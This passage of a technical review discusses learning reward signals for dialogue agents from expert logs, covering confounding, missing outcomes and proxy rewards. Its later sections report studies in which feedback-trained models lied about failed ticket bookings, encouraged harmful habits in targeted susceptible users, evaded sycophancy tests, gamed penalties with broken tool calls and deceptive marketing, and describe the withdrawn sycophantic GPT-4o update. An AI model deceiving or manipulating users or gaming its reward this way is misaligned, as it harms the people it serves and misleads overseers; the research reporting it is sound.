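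Learn-to-Ask also assumes that the client would have given the same answer if asked earlier and in different words. This is safe enough for a question about a cough. In counselling, a client who mentions self-harm after half an hour might have denied it in the first minute, and the score for the early question would then be wrong.

Avoiding the value function still makes the scores easier for an expert to check. A pharmacist can read a new question beside the list of facts and say whether the grader scored it properly. She can't check a predicted return of 17 for a question that was never asked, because that return depends on the replies that would have followed.

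Methods that only reweight recorded utterances go further by never scoring a new one. Their training avoids this error, but they still depend on what the experts said and how often they said it.

### Passing an inferred reward to an offline learner

A team with no rewards might infer them from the experts' choices and then run offline Q-learning with the inferred rewards. Errors from both steps affect the policy, and they tend to occur on the same utterances, since the inferred reward and the estimated value are both least reliable for utterances missing from the logs. If each error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the two are independent, the score of the highest-scoring of ten unrecorded utterances is about 4.4 points too high, compared with 3.1 for either error alone. The overestimate is larger if the errors share a cause, such as the same language model misreading the same sentence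 in both steps.

A reward inferred by maximum-entropy or adversarial methods may offset some of this, because it already gives low scores to utterances that experts avoid. This acts as a second penalty on unfamiliar utterances, and it applies to the neglected allergy question as well as to nonsense.

Shaping can cause a less obvious failure when the learner's discount factor differs from the one used in the shaping. If the two match, shaping doesn't change the best policy. Suppose that inference returns the hand-written pharmacy reward with an added potential of 12 points per fact, which fits the pharmacist's behaviour as well as the original does, and that the learner has a discount factor of zero. At the opening, a useful question earns 11 points and an immediate recommendation 10 on average, so the learner asks. Once it knows three facts, a recommendation earns 20 − 36 = −16, while even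 a useless question earns −1, so it never stops asking. Under the original reward, the same learner would recommend a medicine at once, because 10 is more than −1.

Inferring the reward also removes a check on predicted values. Under the hand-written scheme, no conversation can earn more than 20 points, so a predicted value of 24 must be an extrapolation error. An inferred reward has no known maximum, and its scale depends on an assumed softmax temperature. Ramachandran and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen score can lead to inherited bias and a policy that exploits the score. They suggest having people choose between pairs of conversations, either alone or together with the automatic score, but acknowledge that this is expensive.

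## Whether the turn caused the outcome

A method that learns from endings takes it for granted that the expert's words helped to bring them about. Suppose a client tells a counsellor about a bad week, and she could answer cheerfully or in a neutral tone. Statisticians give each answer a potential outcome, which is how the conversation would end if she chose that answer. The effect of cheerfulness on this client is the difference between the two:

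effect = Y(cheerful) − Y(neutral)

The expert can give a client only one answer at that turn, so the log contains only the outcome that followed it. Nobody observes what would have happened after the other answer. Analysts therefore compare clients who got a cheerful answer with clients who got a neutral one. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have done equally well after the same answer.

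### When cheerfulness does nothing

Suppose that half of a counselling service's clients are easy to help and half are hard. Easy clients have a good outcome 90 per cent of the time and hard clients 40 per cent, whatever the counsellor says. Counsellors are cheerful with 80 per cent of the easy clients but with only 20 per cent of the hard ones. In 100 conversations, this gives:

| Client | Tone | Conversations | Good outcomes |
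|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cheerful | 40 | 36 |
| Easy | Neutral | 10 | 9 |
| Hard | Cheerful | 10 | 4 |
| Hard | Neutral | 40 | 16 |

Cheerful conversations end well 80 per cent of the time and neutral ones 50 per cent. The 30-point gap is entirely due to confounding, because the kind of client affects both the counsellor's tone and the ending. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias in place. The gap could even hide harm, since cheerful conversations would still end well 78 per cent of the time if cheerfulness lowered a hard client's chances of a good ending from 40 to 30 per cent.

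A model trained to imitate the good conversations would be cheerful 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the transcript did not reveal which clients were easy, offline Q-learning would assign the cheerful reply a value of 0.8 and the neutral one 0.5, so the resulting policy would be cheerful with everyone.

Confounding can also make a good action look bad. Counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts when something a client writes worries them, so the clients they ask are in more danger, and those conversations probably end badly more often. A reward learned from those endings would discourage asking.

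If the log recorded which clients were easy, an analyst could compare cheerful and neutral conversations among clients of the same difficulty, and the gap would disappear. An imperfect record would remove only part of the gap. Suppose an intake form classifies 80 per cent of clients correctly, regardless of the counsellor's tone. Among clients with the same classification, cheerful conversations still do 22 points better. If counsellors were cheerful with every easy client and no hard one, even a perfect record would not help, because there would be no neutral conversations with easy clients to compare.

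### The counsellors at Crisis Text Line

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied this problem with data from Crisis Text Line, a free service whose volunteer counsellors help people in distress by text message. They asked whether the service would get better outcomes by giving more conversations to counsellors with a certain tendency, such as writing long messages. They did not try to estimate the effect of single remarks.

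The study covers the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least 80 conversations. Together they had handled 1,180,473 conversations, 83 per cent of the service's total, but the analysis uses only the first 80 from each counsellor. The first measure of success is a survey that asked clients whether the conversation had helped. Clients rated 29 per cent of conversations, and 87 per cent of those ratings were positive. The second measure is whether the conversation reached a proper close, which 72 per cent did. In the rest, the client stopped replying.

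Selection bias arises because counsellors meet different clients. Conversations reach a proper close 75 per cent of the time between midnight and 6 a.m. and 68 per cent of the time between noon and 6 p.m., so a counsellor who works nights starts with an advantage. Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns clients at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counsellors only within a shift, defined as the same six hours on the same day of the week within a three-month period.

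Interactional bias arises because a counsellor's words are partly a reaction to the client. For example, counsellors say "you're welcome" after clients thank them. Those conversations have presumably gone well, but saying the phrase more often wouldn't help anyone. To deal with this, the researchers measured each counsellor's behaviour in half of her conversations and her outcomes in the other half.

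The worked case shows why separate batches help. Suppose two counsellors behave identically with each type of client, but in one batch of conversations, by luck, 60 per cent of the first counsellor's clients are easy and only 40 per cent of the second's are. The first is cheerful in 56 per cent of her conversations and gets a good outcome in 70 per cent. The second is cheerful in 44 per cent and gets a good outcome in 60 per cent, so cheerfulness seems to be linked to success. In a separate batch, the luck is likely to even out, and so is the difference in outcomes. Separate batches would not help if one counsellor always worked an easier shift, which is why the study needs both remedies.

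Some apparent effects did not hold up under these checks. In the raw data, counsellors with longer conversations reached a proper close much more often, but largely because a conversation that the client abandons is cut short by definition. Abandoned conversations averaged 20.0 messages and closed ones 28.4. Most of the link vanished when behaviour and outcome came from separate conversations, and what remained was not statistically significant within shifts. Positive language also went with better outcomes, but largely because of the clients and the circumstances, much as in the worked case. The more promising tendencies, both for ratings, were writing longer messages and using words similar to the client's.

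The remaining effects were small. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two counsellors would get better ratings in a later shift, based on their behaviour in their first 40 conversations. It was right 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that used the counsellors' past ratings instead was right 53.1 per cent of the time. Predictions of proper closes based on behaviour were right 50.8 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

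They then simulated a policy that gave all the conversations in a shift to the quarter of counsellors with the best predicted outcomes. The share of good ratings rose in 74 per cent of the 55 shifts that had enough data, but proper closes did not increase significantly. The simulation assumes that the chosen counsellors would do just as well with a much heavier workload. Assignment within shifts is also only approximately random, since the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thoughts and experienced counsellors can take several conversations at once.

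### From choosing counsellors to scoring turns

This design can help decide which counsellors should take more conversations, but it can't score a single turn. The right score for a turn depends on the circumstances of its conversation, and the design removes those by averaging over 40 conversations.

A tendency can also be a sign of skill without causing success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long messages may simply reflect eloquence, in which case telling counsellors to write more might achieve nothing. Rewarding a language model for length would be worse, because the model can keep making its replies longer, as happened with Wiliński and colleagues' frozen reward.

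In *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) scored individual messages from the same service by whether they look back at what the client has said (e.g. "sounds frustrating") or move the conversation forward (e.g. by asking whom the client has confided in). Counsellors looked back more in the conversations that clients rated as helpful. A difficult client could cause both a forward-looking style and a bad rating, so the researchers repeated the analysis by counsellor and found the same pattern. They left the causal effect to future work.

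Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, looked for the moments when the counsellor's next reply matters most. Each time she is about to answer, a language model trained on the service's conversations writes ten possible replies. For each reply, a second model, the forecaster, estimates the probability that the client will eventually abandon the conversation. If the ten estimates vary widely, the moment counts as pivotal.

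The forecaster was right 73 per cent of the time. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 95 seconds at the least pivotal tenth, which suggests that they sensed something was at stake. Their actual replies at pivotal moments lowered the predicted risk more often in successful conversations than in those that clients abandoned.

Using the ten forecasts as scores for the ten replies can mislead, because the forecaster was trained on real replies, which reveal something about the client as well as affecting them. In the worked case, if the transcript did not show which clients were easy, a forecaster would put the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent after a cheerful reply and 50 per cent after a neutral one. It would make the same predictions for replies that a language model had written without knowing the client. The moment would look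 pivotal even though nothing the counsellor could say would change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal link.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out what an analyst would need to estimate the effect of one message. The estimate compares the average outcomes of two messages, a and a′, after the same conversation history h:

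E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)]

The choice between the messages must not depend on anything outside the history that also affects the outcome. Both messages must also have some chance of occurring after that history. Finally, a message must have a stable meaning, which is hard to guarantee. For example, "I understand your concern" is sympathetic after a respectful exchange but can seem sarcastic after a series of dismissive answers.

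Full transcripts almost never repeat, so Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by features such as topic or tone. This makes it possible to compare histories, but anything the grouping ignores can again confound the result.

### When the answer changes, so does the reaction

Even without confounding, we can't use a log to directly grade an answer that nobody gave. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (Zhao and Jiang, ByteDance, 2026) calls this the moving-target problem. In mathematics or programming, a new answer can be checked the same way as the old one, but in a conversation the client's next message is a reaction to the old answer. If the pharmacist recommends ibuprofen and the client says he is allergic to it, his reply doesn't show how he would have reacted to paracetamol.

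Learn-to-Ask avoids the problem by assuming that a client's facts stay the same however the question is put, while Hong and colleagues use a language model to simulate the new reaction. Zhao and Jiang keep the logged answer and try to predict the logged reaction. Their predictor is a language model with fixed weights, and only its written instructions change. It reads the context, the client's request and the answer, then predicts whether the client's next sign will show that the answer resolved the matter. Another model reviews the predictor's mistakes, especially confident predictions of success that turned out wrong, and proposes small edits to the instructions. An edit is kept only if it improves accuracy on held-out conversations. Because the answers never change, every prediction can be checked against the client's actual reaction in the log.

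The final instructions gave more than 75 per cent accuracy on conversations from a sales assistant. About half of the test cases were resolved, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. Zhao and Jiang do not publish the number of conversations, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

The instructions contain some sensible rules. For example, "OK" may mean only that the client has seen the answer, and advice to wait a few days and adjust a setting "appropriately" is too vague because it gives no target value. Zhao and Jiang propose using such rules to write better answers, but they have not tested whether clients respond better to these answers, and they say a new answer would still need fresh human judgements or a live trial.

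That test is important because a predictor can be accurate without having learned what makes an answer work. In the worked case, a predictor could simply forecast good outcomes for easy clients and bad outcomes for everyone else. It would be right 77 per cent of the time on a balanced test set but useless for improving replies. The rules that Zhao and Jiang report are about the content of the answers, so their predictor has probably learned more than which clients are easy to please, though the accuracy figure alone can't establish this.

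Testing on more conversations from the same logs may not reveal the problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to varying degrees. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. A policy that writes new answers can break the correlations in old logs in the same way. For example, if the experts were mostly cheerful with easy clients, the policy can be cheerful with hard ones.

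Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also show that users' aims can be a confounder. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people do, and they may also prefer answers full of technical terms. A reward model that learns mostly from experts' reactions to such questions may then misjudge what other people want when they ask them. The same confounding can arise in expert logs, because clients decide both what to bring up and how to react.

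In a simulation of this problem, one group of users judged answers by how helpful they were and another by how harmless. When the training data contained only each group's judgements on its own kind of prompt, the reward models correctly predicted its judgements on the other kind less than 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy improved when each group also judged some of the other's prompts in the training data. A training method that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a clue also helped, but only if the data already included some of these judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers change how they collect data, ideally by assigning prompts and answers to people at random.

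### What the expert knew

A pharmacist on the phone can hear that a client is short of breath, so she sends him to a doctor. Another client says the same words but sounds well, and she recommends a cough syrup. The two transcripts are identical up to her decision, so a model can't learn from them why she treated the clients differently. Fresh and Shin limit their analysis to text but note that real conversations also involve intonation, volume, gestures and facial expressions.

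Leaving a client's file out of the log can cause even bigger problems. Suppose a pharmacist asks about allergies only when a client has no file, because the files already list allergies. The table gives invented rates of bad reactions to the medicine.

| Client | What she does | Bad reactions | If nobody asked or checked a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a file | Reads it and skips the question | 0.1% | 3% |
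| Has no file | Asks about allergies | 1% | 3% |

In the log, bad reactions are ten times as common after the allergy question as without it. If a model learned to skip the question and couldn't see the clients' files, 3 per cent of its clients would have bad reactions. To correct this, the log would have to include what the pharmacist could see, such as the client's file.

It is easier to tell whether a reply caused the outcome when a language model wrote the reply. If the model chose its replies from the transcript alone, a hidden fact about the client, such as their mood, can still affect the outcome, but it can affect the reply only through words in the transcript.

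An expert may also misjudge how well her own methods work. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied simulated users who learn by trial and error but misperceive some of the results. Suppose an opening works 60 per cent of the time, but a counsellor mistakes half of her failures for successes, so she sees a success rate of 80 per cent. If she misjudges every opening this way, she will choose between them exactly as an unbiased counsellor would if the higher rates were real. Biechy and colleagues proved that when the bias is fixed, no record of choices alone, however long, can distinguish the two counsellors.

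In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true results could tell biased users from unbiased ones. This is a good reason to join outcome records to transcripts, even though using outcomes introduces confounding.

Confirmation bias is different because it grows with a person's confidence in an option. Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can detect it by making the favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. Detection took 16 to 27 rounds in simulations, which the researchers consider far too disruptive for real use. They also say that real studies should never fabricate outcomes.

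### Conversations that end in silence

Many conversations end with a message that gets no reply. In *Having Lunch Now*, a 2025 study of a daily planning assistant, users left the last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations, or 32.4 per cent. The share was 28 per cent at Crisis Text Line. Zhang and colleagues point out that clients may stop replying for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as a low phone battery.

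It can also be unclear whether a conversation has ended. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of written conversations at a telephone company's contact centre, notes that customers can take breaks and chats may be inactive for long periods. Anyone who uses silence to mark the ending has to choose how long it must last. Nguyen and colleagues use the counsellor's last message instead. If it contains a phrase such as "haven't heard from you", or a question that the client never answered, they count the conversation as abandoned.

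Abandoned conversations are also an incomplete measure of failure. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that when a system failed to understand users' needs, about 64.3 per cent gave more information, 17.1 per cent switched to a human agent and only 9.7 per cent left.

Zhao and Jiang leave out silent endings when their meaning is unclear. This keeps doubtful labels out of the data, but can favour an expert who drives people away. Suppose two sales assistants each have 100 conversations:

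| Style | Thanks | Complaints | Silence | Success rate without silent endings | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusque | 40 | 5 | 55 | 89% | 40–95% |
| Patient | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60–80% |

The brusque assistant has the better record if the analyst leaves out silent customers, perhaps because dissatisfied customers leave without complaining. The ranges in the last column run from the result if every silent customer was dissatisfied to the result if every one was satisfied. The ranges overlap, so the log can't show which style is better.

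Missing ratings cause the same difficulty. At Crisis Text Line, clients rated about 25 per cent of conversations positively and 4 per cent negatively, and left 71 per cent unrated. The share that helped could in principle be anywhere from 25 to 96 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that counsellors who received more ratings were hardly more or less likely to receive good ones, which gives some reassurance about comparisons between counsellors. Comparisons of single turns could still be biased, because a particular remark might make a dissatisfied client less likely to answer the survey.

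### What trials and better records would repair

Randomisation removes confounding only for the effect of what is randomised. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Both users were randomly assigned the same chatbot, but they had very different conversations. The trial would measure the effect of the instructions, not the effect of having an uncivil conversation.

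| Remedy | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assign clients to experts at random | A fair comparison of experts | Which remarks helped |
| Randomise the opening message | The effect of that message | Which quality of the message mattered |
| Randomise one later turn | The effect of that turn in similar situations | Its effect at other points |
| Record the probability of each reply | A fair comparison using old logs | Replies that were never used |
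| Run a live trial of two systems | The effect of using one system instead of the other | Which turn made the difference |

Randomising a single turn comes closest to measuring what the turn's score should represent. NJFun, the telephone service of Singh and colleagues, did this by choosing at random among sensible options. A counselling service could randomise only between replies that its counsellors considered equally acceptable. It would also need about 7,700 conversations with each version of a turn to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in proper closes from 72 to 74 per cent. A large service could do this for a few important turns, but not for every possible reply.

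Recorded probabilities can correct confounding after the fact. Suppose software had chosen the tone in the worked case and recorded a probability of 80 per cent for cheerfulness with each easy client and 20 per cent with each hard one. An analyst can weight each conversation by one divided by the probability of the tone it used. The 40 cheerful conversations with easy clients then count 1.25 times each, and the 10 with hard clients count five times:

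(36 × 1.25 + 4 × 5) / (40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) = 65 per cent

The neutral conversations also come to 65 per cent, so the false advantage disappears, and the analyst doesn't need to know which clients were easy. But human experts do not record such probabilities, and conversations with large weights make the estimate less precise. Crisis Text Line's shift records help in a similar way with how clients were assigned to counsellors, but they contain no information about how a counsellor chose her words.

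A live trial also solves the moving-target problem, because real clients react to the new answers. *Reward-Driven Interaction* describes a two-week trial from 2025 that split users evenly between two versions of a dialogue system, each with a different method of predicting satisfaction. The researchers took 1,000 user queries from each group, and annotators read the surrounding conversation to judge whether each user was satisfied. If about 30 per cent are dissatisfied, a difference of less than four percentage points between samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

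The systems must also stay the same throughout a trial. Fresh and Shin warn that if a system learns from earlier users, later users get a different policy, and the result no longer describes either policy.

Even in a randomised trial, one version may get a higher average rating because it drives dissatisfied clients away before they reach the survey. The trial therefore needs an outcome that the service can record for every client, such as whether the conversation reached a proper close.

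## Whether the recorded outcome is what the expert wanted

A good pharmacist might refuse to make a certain remark even if a fair trial had shown that it leads to more sales. Sales are a proxy, an easily recorded substitute for an aim that is hard to record, and they can rise while clients do worse. The same is true of the other outcomes that services commonly record.

| Recorded outcome | What the expert wants | A way to raise the outcome that she would refuse |
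|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A suitable medicine, or a referral if none is suitable | Sell cough syrup to a client with chest pain |
| Helpfulness rating | A client who copes better | Agree that everyone else is to blame |
| Longer conversation | A client who says what he needs to and then manages alone | Leave each problem half solved so that he keeps writing |
| Completed diagnosis | The right condition, or an honest "I can't tell" | Name the commonest condition without asking about the dangerous one |

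Some outcomes are ambiguous even when nobody is trying to raise them. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a search engine that puts an AI-written summary above its results. Search companies usually treat more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a sign of satisfaction. When the results appear below a summary, a visit that long may mean that the summary left the question unanswered or made the user curious about something else. A long counselling session is just as hard to interpret, because the client may have talked openly or made no progress.

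### Why expert logs look safe

Experts observe limits that they rarely state, and those limits keep the proxy and the aim together. Suppose pharmacists reply in one of three ways, with these invented results:

| Reply | Share of logs | Clients who buy | Clients who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague recommendation | 49.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Careful recommendation | 49.5% | 50% | 45% |
| False promise of a cure by tomorrow | 1% | 80% | 10% |

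A policy trained on purchases alone would learn to make the false promise every time. Sales would rise from 40 to 80 per cent, and the share of clients who benefit would fall from 32 to 10 per cent. An analyst could still reasonably conclude that purchases are a sound reward, because in 99 per cent of these logs the reply that sells more also helps more. Wei and colleagues' 1.87-fold purchase rate could likewise come from better advice or from harder selling.

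A reward inferred from the pharmacists' choices would preserve part of the limit. Under the softmax formula, the false promise would score 3.9 points below either of the other replies, because the pharmacists so rarely make it. A reward based only on the outcome doesn't take their choices into account.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used simulated users and no expert logs. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model rated its replies, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. Before the first round, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all the situations.

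In one situation, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging these habits.

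Few real clients would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations rated harmful encouragement highly, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

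The remedies only partly worked. Ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and steered users away from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models.

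The researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. It examined ratings of real conversations with an AI assistant and found that conversations that could disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The comparison is observational, but it suggests that a model trained on such ratings would learn from some conversations that could disempower users.

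### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

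Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, offline test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

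The episode involved live users and no expert logs. It is weaker evidence about ratings than the simulations, because several things changed at once and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on feedback, but the finding did not hold for OpenAI's untuned models. Ratings may therefore strengthen a tendency a model already has.

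### Reactions and sales in live services

Meta's assistant lets users put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

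Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model trained on hearts learned to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. A pharmacy model trained on clients' hearts could likewise lose the habit of asking follow-up questions, which is its most useful one.

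*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI characters for social chat to increase engagement, which is close to rewarding longer conversations. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased both the share of users who engaged and how much those users engaged, the latter by up to 19.4 per cent. In the eighth, a learned reward scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, far more often than usual, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use also rose sharply. All these results measure engagement, so even the seven successes don't establish that users were better off.

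Models can exploit rewards based on programmers' reactions too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, retrained a coding assistant on its users' responses as often as every five hours. At first they discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the assistant learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. A model penalised for bad medical recommendations might keep asking questions and never recommend anything.

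The team fixed both problems. They argue that cheating is easier to notice in live use because users who are trying to get something done complain. That is plausible for programmers, who can see when code fails, but a client who is happy with the wrong medicine may never find out it was wrong, and so never complain.

Only one of these studies starts from records of professional conversations. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent to imitate 31,000 real sales dialogues from the Chinese company Meituan. They then trained it further with simulated customers, rewarding sales and penalising false promises and banned terms. The sales rate rose from 22.2 to 24.4 per cent and the compliance score from 59.1 to 66.7. Sales and honesty can therefore improve together when the reward includes both. Another training method achieved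 a higher compliance score, 68.5, but a lower sales rate, 22.5 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also count a lower "identity detection rate" as an improvement. They don't define the term, but it appears to mean how often customers notice they are talking to a machine. If so, many good salespeople would object to that goal.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to increase sales in a simulated market and told them to stay truthful. Training raised sales by 6.3 per cent, but it also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. This study used no expert logs either.

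### Feedback after the consequences

Most of the reactions in these studies came before the user could know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback improves when people learn the outcome before giving it. A chatbot advised shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper might, for example, require a television with 8K resolution.

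The shopper's real benefit was measured separately from satisfaction. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the benefit is 0.8 if the shopper pays $500 when a $400 television was suitable.

A language model played the shoppers and judged the chatbot's service. One chatbot was trained on judgements made at the end of the conversation, and another on judgements made after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. The first chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero, because it learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

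The researchers then recruited 200 people, half for each chatbot, to make imaginary purchases using replies that the chatbots had written in advance.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

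The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a service that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The simulation works because a false claim can change what a shopper expects but not which features the simulated product has. The simulation doesn't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. But simulating whether a medicine will help a client is much harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution. This experiment used no expert logs, but a pharmacy could apply the idea by linking its own logs to refunds, complaints or a follow-up survey.

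### What the remedies cost

Later outcomes take time to arrive, and many clients never report them. More also happens between the conversation and the outcome, which makes confounding worse. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from single replies than hearts are. A later outcome can also be a bad proxy, since a client may keep coming back because he has become dependent on the counsellor.

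Combining several outcomes makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one of them, but someone has to choose the weights. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) adds scores for compliance and empathy at each turn to a simulated customer's final satisfaction, with a separate weight for each principle. Differences in scale can also change the rewards' influence unintentionally. Suppose the reward for a sale has a standard deviation of 10 points and the reward for each turn has a standard deviation of 1. If an algorithm adds them and divides by the standard deviation of the total, a one-point difference between turns shrinks to about 0.1. Yang and colleagues avoid this by standardising the two rewards separately. Without that step, their compliance score fell from 66.7 to 64.1.

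Developers can also add explicit safety requirements to an inferred reward, such as a penalty for recommending a medicine without asking about allergies. If the penalty is too small, the model can still increase its total reward by breaking the requirement. *RL-ADA* (2026), a method for training customer service agents, deducts 1.2 points for a missed identity check, while a judge's score for the conversation can range from −2 to 2. If skipping the check raised the judge's score by 1.5, the agent would gain 0.3 points overall. A strict rule that blocks any medicine recommendation until the model has asked about allergies would avoid this, but would lead to some unnecessary questions. With either approach, experts have to spell out their unstated limits, and nothing in the added requirements stops the model from breaking any they forget.

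The remaining remedy is to keep the policy close to the experts' behaviour. The next table applies the earlier formula for this to the three pharmacy replies, using purchases as the value. A smaller α lets the policy move further from the behaviour in the logs.

| Policy | False promises | Clients who buy | Clients who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs | 1% | 40% | 32% |
| α = 0.2 | 6% | 47% | 37% |
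| α = 0.1 | 26% | 56% | 34% |
| α = 0.05 | 89% | 77% | 14% |

A little optimisation helps clients because it mostly replaces vague recommendations with careful ones. More optimisation harms them, but purchases rise throughout, so we can't tell from sales figures when to stop. Han and colleagues penalised their model for departing from the logs, and it still learned to say goodbye too often. A strong penalty is safer, but it gives up much of the possible improvement and preserves the experts' omissions.

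### Checking a recovered reward

A developer can test a reward before using it, whether it came from experts' choices or from outcomes. The easiest test is to check how often the reward agrees with experts on turns held out of training. The reward scores the expert's reply and several alternatives, and the developer counts how often the expert's reply scores highest. The held-out turns should come from a later period than the training data, because agreement can fall over time. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models agreed with annotators on 72.5 per cent of comparisons from stored conversations in its latest training period, but on only 56 to 58 per cent from later periods. On live conversations from those later periods, agreement was 50 to 51 per cent, no better than chance.

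It also helps to use turns on which several experts agree. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against single annotators' labels, training seemed to raise its accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent. But experts can agree out of habit, so even perfect agreement doesn't establish good judgement. A cloned model's log-probabilities would score well on this test, even though an allergy question that experts neglect to ask ranks near the bottom.

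A second test uses deliberately bad replies. Pharmacists could write replies that would increase sales in ways they would refuse to use, such as promising a cure by tomorrow, and check that the reward ranks them below ordinary replies. These bad replies must not appear in the training data. A reward that passes can still favour a bad reply that nobody thought to write, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such replies. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models did well on standard tests partly because those tests were designed to detect different faults.

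Training a fresh policy on the reward tests it under that pressure. The policy should start from a different model than the one used to learn the reward, and experts should read its replies, since the reward can rise without the replies improving. A second reward model or a second set of conversations can give an early warning. In Nie and colleagues' failed version, the reward scored the new replies higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7 per cent on internal ones. Testing whole consultations also requires a simulated client. A pass means only that training this policy for this long exposed no serious flaw. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes when hearts had a weight of 0.1, but they did at 0.3.

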